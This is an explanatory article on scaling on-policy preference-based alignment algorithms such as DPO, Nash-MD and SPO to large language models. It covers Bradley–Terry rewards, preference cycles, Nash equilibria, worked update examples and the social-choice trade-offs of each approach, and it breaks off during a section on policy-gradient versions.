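# Scaling on-policy preference-based alignment algorithms faithfully to large language models

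## What are on-policy preference-based alignment algorithms, and why is it hard to scale them faithfully?

On-policy preference-based alignment algorithms fit a language model's behaviour to what people want by training it on comparisons between its own responses. An annotator, either a person or another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The algorithm then changes the model to make responses like the winner more likely. "On-policy" means that the model in its current state writes the responses used for training.

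Some of these algorithms come with proofs about the model that training will reach. The proofs assume that every training step computes certain quantities exactly, which no one can do for a large language model. Scaling such an algorithm faithfully means replacing the exact steps with feasible ones that stay close enough that the proof remains relevant to the result.

### The language model as a policy

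A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

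Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $m$ tokens, $y_j$ is its $j$-th token and $y_{<j}$ denotes the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, a "policy" is a rule that gives each action a probability. Here $\pi$ is the policy, and a complete response counts as a single action.

Much of the difficulty of scaling these algorithms comes from the number of possible actions, where each action is a complete response. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{510}$ different responses of exactly 100 tokens.

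### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that the annotator preferred and a response $y^-$ that lost. The usual way to turn such pairs into something a policy can maximise is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It supposes that each response has a scalar reward $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

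$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that the annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. It is 50% when the two rewards are equal and about 73% when the reward of $y$ is one point higher. Adding ten points to every response's reward doesn't change this probability.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, collect preferences and fit a reward model $r$, usually a second neural network, by minimising

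$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. In the last phase, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$$

The averages run over prompts and over the policy's own responses to them. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on responses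 similar to those it was trained on, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The recipe works, but it needs a lot of memory and sampling. The common implementation is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO keeps four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference, the reward model and a "value" model that predicts future reward) and needs newly sampled responses at every gradient step.

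Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids most of this with a piece of algebra. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words: take the reference policy, multiply each response's probability by the exponential of its scaled reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Unfortunately $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward through the policy, $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley–Terry formula. Since the formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs:

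$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training on each pair raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with a larger update when the policy currently ranks the two wrongly. It requires no separate reward model and no sampling. However, the pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the policy gets no feedback on its new outputs as training changes it. The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

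### When no score fits

The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about annotators, and it can be false. A preference function, $\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)$, is more general because it doesn't require responses to have scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$ for prompt $x$. Its only constraint is that the probabilities of the two orderings add up to one.

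An old puzzle from voting theory, the Condorcet paradox, makes the difference concrete. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply it to three responses and three equally large groups of people:

| Share of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
| one third | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_1$ |
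| one third | $y_3$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |

Each individual here has consistent preferences, yet two thirds of the population prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. The population's preferences are therefore intransitive, and no reward can agree with all three majorities, because it would need $r(y_1)>r(y_2)>r(y_3)>r(y_1)$. Liu and colleagues also prove that if there are no exact ties and no such cycle, some reward orders every pair correctly.

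Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that the Bradley–Terry model fits preferences exactly only if their log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, which is a stricter requirement than a correct ordering. In the table, each step has odds of two to one, so the sum is $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$ and the model cannot fit exactly.

The condition can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards rank B first because B beats C by such a wide margin. A policy that maximised this reward would favour B, even though most people prefer A to B.

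Liu and colleagues show that, with at least three annotators, the probability of finding at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This doesn't establish that cycles are common, since a single cycle among many responses is enough to satisfy the theorem. The theorem also assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently from a distribution that gives every response a fair chance of being ranked first.

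Measured preference cycles are real but weak. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive human votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Pooling votes across different prompts and voters can itself create cycles.

Language models used as annotators also produce cyclic preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare the answers of three chatbots at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on about 4% to 8% of instructions, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. Some of this intransitivity came from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts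 on 20 chatbots contained no outright cycle. Both judges are now old, and the gap between them hints that stronger models may be even more consistent.

On this evidence, cycles alone are a fairly weak reason to give up on rewards. Munos and colleagues give another reason, which matters more for on-policy training. A fitted reward depends on which responses the annotators compared, so a reward model that was adequate for an earlier policy may be inaccurate for the current one. A preference function takes both responses as input and, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, would be the same however the responses were sampled. With finite data, some dependence remains. The argument also applies only if the Bradley–Terry assumption fails somewhere. If the assumption holds exactly, enough data from any broad set of comparisons would recover the same reward differences.

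### A reward that moves

Algorithms that work with a general preference function usually look for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They have no fixed score to climb, so they use the win-rate reward, the probability that a response beats a random response from the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$r_t(x,y) = \sum_{y'}\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\pi_t(y'\mid x)$$

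The subscript $t$ counts training steps, and the reward needs it because a win rate depends on the current policy. In the three-response cycle, if the policy always answers $y_1$, the rewards are 2/3 for $y_3$, 1/2 for $y_1$ and 1/3 for $y_2$. If training then moves the policy to $y_3$, $y_2$ goes from the worst response to the best. Fresh samples help exploration even with an ordinary reward model, which stays fixed, but a win-rate reward also needs them to represent the current opponent, since old samples came from an earlier policy.

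### Three ways of collecting responses

How fresh the samples are is therefore a central design choice. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, distinguish three regimes:

- **Offline:** the algorithm collects no data of its own and learns from a fixed dataset. DPO in its original form belongs here.
- **Purely on-policy:** the algorithm samples from the latest policy, updates on those samples immediately and then discards them. It uses no other data.
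- **Batched on-policy:** the algorithm samples from the current policy at intervals, in batches the size of a whole dataset, and may train on each batch for several passes. The policy can change a good deal between one collection and the next, and responses from other sources may join the mix.

The boundaries between these regimes are not sharp. Rosset and colleagues call their batched method on-policy but admit that this is an "abuse of terminology", since it also trains on responses from a stronger teacher model. DPO can also move between regimes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an online version that samples responses from the current policy, asks for a preference, adds the new pair to the dataset and updates with the usual DPO loss. Because the old pairs stay in the dataset, training is not purely on-policy even though data collection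 is.

### Where the question comes from

In April 2024, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research wrote of the existing equilibrium-seeking algorithms, "How to scale these algorithms up faithfully is still under-investigated." They were referring in particular to Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, and Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), from Swamy, Dann and colleagues' *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

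They objected that the algorithms were mainly purely on-policy, and that some needed a separately estimated preference function or a reward that changed over time. A PPO-style implementation then has to update the policy, the reward and a baseline at the same time, and each depends on the others. The baseline is the value model's prediction of the reward, which the algorithm subtracts from the actual reward to reduce noise.

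The experiments at the time support this complaint. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on continuous control (simulated movement tasks), not on language models. Munos and colleagues trained language models on a summarisation task, but they presented the results as an illustration that the approach can run in practice and said a proper comparison would need larger experiments.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen methods in this family and describes a move from optimising against a fixed opponent to self-play, in which the policy competes with itself. The number of methods does not show whether any of them, on a large model, still carries out the computation that its proof is about.

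### What a large model forces one to approximate

The win-rate reward is an expectation over all responses. For 100-token answers, computing it exactly means averaging over about $10^{510}$ opponents and requires the exact value of $\mathcal{P}$ for each, whereas an annotator usually gives a single yes or no. In practice, the algorithm samples a few opponents and counts wins. Five comparisons give an estimate with a standard error of up to 0.22, which is too large to reliably separate a response that wins 60% of the time from one that wins 40%. A hundred comparisons reduce the error to at most 0.05, but each response to each prompt would need that many.

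In theory, the maximisation step then finds the best next policy among all probability distributions over responses. Munos and colleagues prove convergence for a tabular policy, which stores a separate, freely adjustable probability for every response. Zeng and colleagues note that computing an optimal policy of this form exactly requires knowing all the available actions. A neural network instead shares parameters across responses, so a gradient step that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others that were not sampled, and the optimiser stops after a limited number of steps, whether or not it has reached the maximum.

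Finally, the samples should come from the current policy, but every gradient step slightly changes the policy and its win-rate reward. Purely on-policy training therefore generates new text at every step, which is slow and takes a lot of compute for a large model. Batched training generates the text for many steps at once, so the data falls behind the policy. All of these approximations also share the same budget, so annotator calls used to measure one round's win rates more accurately are not available for sampling the next round sooner.

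## What would an exact algorithm compute?

An exact algorithm would treat alignment as a game between two policies and look for a policy that no opponent can beat. For each prompt, both policies write a response and the annotator picks a winner. Each prompt is a separate game, so the formulas can leave out the prompt $x$.

### The preference game

A policy's payoff is its win rate. Munos and colleagues define the win rate of a policy $\pi$ against an opponent $\pi'$ as

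$$\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y\succ y')\big]$$

The two players' win rates add up to one, so whatever one gains the other loses. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Because the game is symmetric, one policy can fill both roles:

$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$$

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, and by symmetry this policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. Swamy and colleagues call it the minimax winner, a name from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

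If a majority prefers one response to each alternative, that response is a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy always gives it. Otherwise, ties aside, the equilibrium policy has to randomise. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle with equal margins, it gives each response a third of the time.

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from being unbeatable:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\mathcal{P}(\pi'\succ\pi)-\tfrac12 = \max_{y}\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi)-\tfrac12$$

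The two forms agree because a mixed opponent's win rate is an average over its responses, so it can't exceed the win rate of its best single response. With three responses, computing exploitability takes only a short list of win rates, but for a language model the maximum runs over every possible response.

### Adding a reference policy

Munos and colleagues also define a regularised game, in which each player pays for drifting from the reference policy:

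$$\mathcal{P}_\beta(\pi\succ\pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The original game can have many. If annotators are indifferent between all responses, for instance, every policy is an equilibrium. The regularised solution satisfies

$$\pi^\star_\beta(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi^\star_\beta)}{\beta}\Big)$$

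where $\propto$ means equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the closed-form solution behind DPO with a win rate in place of the reward. Here, however, the unknown policy appears on both sides, so an algorithm has to approach it step by step. Game theorists know this solution as a quantal response equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes.

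Because of the penalty, the regularised equilibrium can lose in the original game. The definition implies that its exploitability is at most $\beta\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, where $y$ is the strongest challenger. With $\beta = 0.01$, a challenger that the reference policy generates with probability 0.001 wins at most 57% of the time. If the challenger is a long response with reference probability $e^{-100}$, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

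### Two exact updates

SPO, from Swamy and colleagues, aims at the equilibrium of the original game. In each round it computes the win-rate reward $r_t(y)=\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi_t)$ of every response and reweights the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_t(y)}{\eta}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the update target. It is also the exact solution of a small optimisation problem, which is to maximise $\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi_t)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$. The coefficient $\eta$ penalises movement away from the current policy, so a large $\eta$ means small steps, whereas $\beta$ ties the policy to a fixed reference throughout training. (Swamy and colleagues multiply by a learning rate instead of dividing by $\eta$, and in most of their paper they scale preferences from −1 to 1. Both only change the units.)

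Older methods for such games train two policies against each other, which is unstable and doubles the memory. Swamy and colleagues prove that a single policy playing against itself is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two policies that start out identical and follow the same update rule stay identical.

SPO's guarantee covers the average iterate: the mixture $\bar\pi$ that picks one of the $T$ policies at random for each response. The reason is short. A fixed challenger $y$ beats this mixture at its average win rate over the run, so

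$$\mathrm{expl}(\bar\pi) = \max_y\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y) - \tfrac12$$

The subtracted half is the policy's score against itself in each round, so the difference is the average regret, or how much better the best fixed response would have done than the policies the algorithm played. The SPO update is a "no-regret" rule, which means this average tends to zero.

For a uniform starting policy over $N$ responses and a well-chosen $\eta$, the standard bound on exploitability after $T$ updates is $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$. Reducing this bound to 0.05 takes about 220 updates with three responses and about 235,000 with $10^{510}$. These are worst-case figures, and they grow slowly with the number of responses, but each update has to be exact. Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, when one response beats all the others by a clear margin.

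Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, aims at the regularised equilibrium. It first pulls the current policy part of the way back to the reference, then applies the same kind of reweighting:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\beta/\eta_t}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta_t},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mathcal{P}(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}{\eta_t}\Big)$$

The blended policy $\tilde\pi_t$ serves as both the starting point of the step and the opponent. Ordinary mirror descent, the method that Nash-MD modifies, starts the step from the same blend but measures win rates against the unblended $\pi_t$. (Munos and colleagues write $\tau$ for $\beta$ and use a learning rate equal to $1/\eta_t$.)

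Nash-MD's guarantee covers the last iterate. Munos and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})\le\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{\eta_t}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_\beta\,\|\,\pi_t)+\frac{2}{\eta_t^2}$$

Each update removes a fraction $\beta/\eta_t$ of the remaining distance and adds an error from taking a finite step. If the steps shrink on the schedule $\eta_t=\beta(t+2)/2$, the distance after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. This bound doesn't depend on the number of responses, but it grows as $1/\beta^2$ as the penalty $\beta$ shrinks. With $\beta=0.1$, it takes about 80,000 updates to guarantee a distance of 0.01.

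The difference between average and last iterate matters a lot for language models because the average is a mixture of past policies, and using it requires keeping every past model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls storing and running them all prohibitive. Swamy and colleagues mention in a footnote that a different no-regret rule would give last-iterate convergence. Later algorithms, including EGPO and the method in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), have proofs about the final policy.

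### One update by hand

A small example shows why SPO needs the average. Suppose response $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each with probability 0.8. The current policy gives them with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and $\eta=0.5$. The win-rate rewards are

$$\begin{aligned} r(a)&=0.6(0.5)+0.3(0.8)+0.1(0.2)=0.56\\ r(b)&=0.6(0.2)+0.3(0.5)+0.1(0.8)=0.35\\ r(c)&=0.6(0.8)+0.3(0.2)+0.1(0.5)=0.59 \end{aligned}$$

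The strongest challenger is $c$, so exploitability is $0.59-0.5=0.09$. Multiplying each probability by $\exp(r/0.5)$ gives 1.839, 0.604 and 0.325. Dividing by their sum, 2.768, gives the next policy, about (0.664, 0.218, 0.118).

The new policy beats the old one 51.8% of the time. Rosset and colleagues prove that an exact update always produces a policy that wins at least $\tfrac12+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)$ of comparisons with its predecessor, which is 50.9% here. Yet $c$ now beats the new policy 63.4% of the time, so exploitability has risen from 0.09 to about 0.134. The update raised the probability of $a$, which was doing well against $b$, and this made the policy easier for $c$ to beat.

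Repeating the exact update gives this history:

| Updates | Policy $(a, b, c)$ | Win rate against previous policy | Win rate against starting policy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | – | 50.0% | 0.090 |
| 1 | (0.66, 0.22, 0.12) | 51.8% | 51.8% | 0.134 |
| 3 | (0.68, 0.11, 0.21) | 51.6% | 54.3% | 0.172 |
| 6 | (0.44, 0.06, 0.50) | 52.8% | 56.3% | 0.115 |
| 10 | (0.10, 0.12, 0.78) | 51.8% | 55.8% | 0.204 |
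| 15 | (0.03, 0.64, 0.33) | 53.5% | 43.6% | 0.093 |
| Average of all 16 policies | (0.33, 0.21, 0.46) | – | 53.1% | 0.040 |

Every policy in the run beats the one before it, but after 15 such improvements the policy loses to the initial one. Repeated wins over the previous model are therefore poor evidence of approaching equilibrium when preferences contain cycles. The average policy does much better than any policy in the table because the run passes through every part of the cycle.

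Smaller steps would not fix the last iterate. From the update formula, the distance to the equilibrium changes in each round by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_t)=\log Z_t-\frac{\mathcal{P}(\pi^\star\succ\pi_t)}{\eta}$$

In this cycle the equilibrium is uniform and ties with every policy, so the last term is exactly $1/(2\eta)$. Unless all three responses have the same win rate, $\log Z_t$ is larger than that, so each exact update moves the policy away from the equilibrium, whatever $\eta$ is. In the table's run, the distance grows from 0.24 to 0.59.

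With regularisation, the policy moves towards the equilibrium instead of away from it. If the reference policy is uniform and $\beta=0.1$, the regularised equilibrium is also uniform. From the same starting point and with the same $\eta$, one Nash-MD update gives about (0.608, 0.243, 0.149), and the distance to the equilibrium falls from 0.24 to 0.17. Exploitability still rises slightly, to 0.11, because the policy spirals inwards and passes through more exploitable policies on the way. Exploitability can therefore rise for a step or two even when a method converges.

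How much of this applies to real training depends on how strong the cycles are. If there is a Condorcet winner, $\mathcal{P}(\pi^\star\succ\pi_t)$ is above one half, and small enough steps bring the policy closer to $\pi^\star$. The cycles that Xing and Xu and colleagues measured were weak, so a large model may rotate slowly, or too little to notice over the few rounds of a typical experiment.

### What "faithful" can mean

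The example also shows that there are different kinds of fidelity. An implementation has *solution fidelity* if the policy it produces is close to the equilibrium that the theory guarantees. It has *update fidelity* if each round of training ends close to the update target. It has *gradient fidelity* if each small step follows, on average, the gradient of the stated objective, computed from responses drawn from the stated policies.

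Perfect update fidelity doesn't guarantee that the final policy is the equilibrium, as the run in the table shows. Nor is it necessary, since an algorithm can reach the equilibrium without ever computing SPO's update target.

Gradient fidelity is the easiest kind to achieve with noisy data. The gradient is linear in the win rate, so a single yes-or-no verdict against a freshly sampled opponent gives an unbiased estimate of it. The update target puts the win rate inside an exponential, where noise doesn't average out. In the worked example, the exact update multiplies the probability of $c$ by 1.06 relative to that of $a$. Using a single random verdict in place of each win rate would make the average multipliers differ by a factor of only 1.04.

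But a correct gradient step can still fall well short of the update target. Rosset and colleagues raise this objection to purely on-policy training, and their improvement guarantee requires reaching the whole target. *EGPO* calls for neural network implementations to be "as faithful as possible" to the tabular version. This means being faithful to its updates, which matters because the method's proof about the final policy relies on them.

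### Is the equilibrium the right goal?

All of this effort presupposes that the equilibrium is worth reaching. Munos and colleagues argue that it respects a diverse population better than a reward does, and give an example with three types of people. Each type cares about one comparison and is indifferent about the rest. They let the shares of the types vary slightly around one third. Taking a larger variation, with shares of 23.3%, 38.3% and 38.3%, makes the pattern easier to see:

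| Type | Share of people | Strict preference | Equilibrium probability of the type's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | $y_2$ over $y_1$ | 38.3% |
| 2 | 38.3% | $y_1$ over $y_3$ | 38.3% |
| 3 | 38.3% | $y_3$ over $y_2$ | 23.3% |

A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always answers $y_1$. If type 1 became slightly more common than the others, that policy would switch entirely to $y_2$. The equilibrium gives all three responses a substantial probability and changes smoothly as the types' shares change.

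The example shows that the equilibrium avoids an arbitrary all-or-nothing choice, but it is weaker as an argument about representation. Type 1 is the smallest group, yet its favourite response gets more probability than the group's share, while type 3's favourite gets less. The equilibrium sets each response's probability by the margin between the other two, because this stops any challenger from winning.

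With full rankings, the mismatch can be larger. If the three groups in the earlier Condorcet table made up 45%, 30% and 25% of the population, the equilibrium would give their favourites probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this complaint in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They require that each group's favourite response be chosen with probability at least some fixed fraction of the group's population share, and show that neither reward maximisation nor the equilibrium meets this requirement for any positive fraction. For example, with only two responses, if 51% of people prefer $y_1$ and 49% prefer $y_2$, both methods always answer $y_1$, and a shift of just over one percentage point makes them always answer $y_2$.

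So the smoothness that Munos and colleagues describe holds only when the preferences still form a cycle. In the Condorcet table with shares of 49%, 26% and 25%, the equilibrium gives the largest group's favourite response half the time. With shares of 51%, 25% and 24%, that response becomes a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium gives it every time.

Changing the payoffs does not easily repair this. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, no payoff that is a smooth function of the preference probability makes a chosen target distribution the unique equilibrium. A payoff that depends on the total number of responses could do so, but nobody knows that number for a language model in any useful sense.

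Their theorem covers games without a KL penalty, and adding the penalty changes the equilibrium. In the 51–49 example with an even reference policy, the regularised equilibrium answers $y_1$ with odds of $\exp(0.01/\beta)$ to one. The probability of $y_1$ is therefore almost exactly 51% at $\beta=0.25$ and 99.995% at $\beta=0.001$. The smaller value is the realistic one, since Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, tried 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and got their best results with 0.001. A real reference policy isn't even, so a strong penalty would mostly reproduce the reference model's existing balance of opinion.

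Defenders of the equilibrium can answer that it was never meant to provide proportional representation. Shi and colleagues prove that it always picks the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative, if there is one. If there isn't, it picks only from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group. Reward maximisation can fail to pick even a Condorcet winner. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, it chooses B, while the equilibrium chooses A, the Condorcet winner.

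The guarantee about Condorcet winners still holds when the annotator model's probabilities are off, as long as the model gets the direction of every majority right. Staying inside the Smith set also requires the probabilities for the two orderings of a pair to add up to one. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee this. A judge with position bias may not either.

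Liu and colleagues also defend the equilibrium on grounds of diversity. It randomises unless there is a Condorcet winner, and they prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses $n$ grows. Under their model of how people rank responses, the probability falls roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ with three annotators. This offers limited reassurance about diversity, because a policy that alternates between three wordings of the same opinion counts as randomising, and most of the responses available to a language model are near-copies of one another.

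Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give a stronger defence in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They suppose that each user has a private utility for every response and compares responses by their own Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter $b$ that sets how reliably a user picks the response with higher utility. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the learned policy.

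For the equilibrium, this ratio is about $b/2$ when $b$ is large, which is the best any method can guarantee. For RLHF and DPO, it is at least about $b$ without a KL penalty. With a penalty, it can grow exponentially in $b$ or be unbounded, depending on which pairs the annotators compared. So a majority-seeking rule can be the safest choice for satisfying users on average, even though it may leave a minority with nothing.

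Proportional alternatives also have drawbacks. The purest version would give each group's favourite response with probability equal to the group's share of the population, but Kim and colleagues show that these shares can't be recovered from pairwise comparisons, because different populations can produce identical win rates. Their method therefore finds the shares consistent with the observed win rates and builds a policy that does reasonably well for all of them, with a setting that trades proportionality against choosing the Condorcet winner. It counts only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second gets no credit. Proportionality is also a strange aim for questions with a correct answer.

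Pásztor and colleagues object instead to the randomness itself, because a policy that gives different answers to the same question can be undesirable where users need consistency. They replace the simultaneous game with a Stackelberg game, in which a Leader first writes a response and a Follower then reads it and tries to write a better one. The Leader's best choice is the response that performs best against its strongest rival, so without regularisation it never needs to randomise. With shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, it would always give the largest group's favourite.

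The guarantee is weaker, however. That response wins only 45% of comparisons against its strongest rival, whereas the equilibrium policy wins at least 50% against any opponent that can't see its answer. The advantage is that the Follower helps individual users who ask for another try. In a cycle with three equal groups, two samples from the equilibrium policy include a given user's favourite 56% of the time, and three samples include it 70% of the time. A Leader's response followed by the Follower's revisions includes it 67% of the time after two responses and always after three.

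In an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the Leader and a neural version of Nash-MD were practically tied, at 50.3% to 49.7%. The Follower's revisions beat the Nash-MD answers 59.4% of the time. A preference model provided the scores, and the Follower had a draft to work from, so the gain is better evidence about training a model to revise than about which equilibrium gives better first answers. The Stackelberg algorithm also has the problem shown in the worked example, because its convergence guarantee covers only the average of its policies.

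## How do policy-gradient versions depart from the exact algorithms?

Because the exact updates are infeasible for a language model, the earliest practical versions used policy gradients. A policy-gradient method samples a response, scores it, and slightly changes the network's parameters to make the response more likely if its score is good and less likely if its score is bad. The simplest such method is REINFORCE.

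### Nash-MD-PG

Munos and colleagues turned Nash-MD into a policy-gradient method, Nash-MD-PG. At each step, the current policy $\pi_\theta$, with network parameters $\theta$, generates a response $y$ to a random prompt $x$, and an opponent generates another response $y'$. As in exact Nash-MD, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}$.

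At a mixing weight of $\alpha=0$, the policy plays against itself. At $\alpha=1$, it plays against the fixed reference. (Munos and colleagues write $\beta$ for the mixing weight and $\tau$ for the KL coefficient, which is $\beta$ here.) A preference model compares the two responses, and the parameters move in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\left(\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

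The bracketed term is the reward. Subtracting one half, the score a response gets against itself, reduces noise without the value model that PPO needs. A single human judgment could replace the preference model's probability.

Policy-gradient versions use one opponent response in place of the average over all opponents, and one gradient step in place of the exact maximisation. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a more faithful version would hold the opponent fixed, take many gradient steps until it had solved the inner maximisation, and only then update the opponent.

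The justification for the single step is that it still follows the right gradient. Exact Nash-MD penalises distance from the mixture, whereas Nash-MD-PG penalises distance from the reference. But at the start of an update, the two penalties have the same gradient up to a factor of $\alpha$, so the methods agree there if the exact step-size coefficient is $\eta=\beta/\alpha$.

A single policy-gradient step moves the policy much less than an exact update would. The best model of Munos and colleagues used $\beta=0.008$ and $\alpha=0.125$, which corresponds to $\eta=0.064$. With these values, if one response wins 60% of the time and another wins 40%, an exact update would multiply the odds of the better one over the worse one by about 23, while a single gradient step changes them only slightly.

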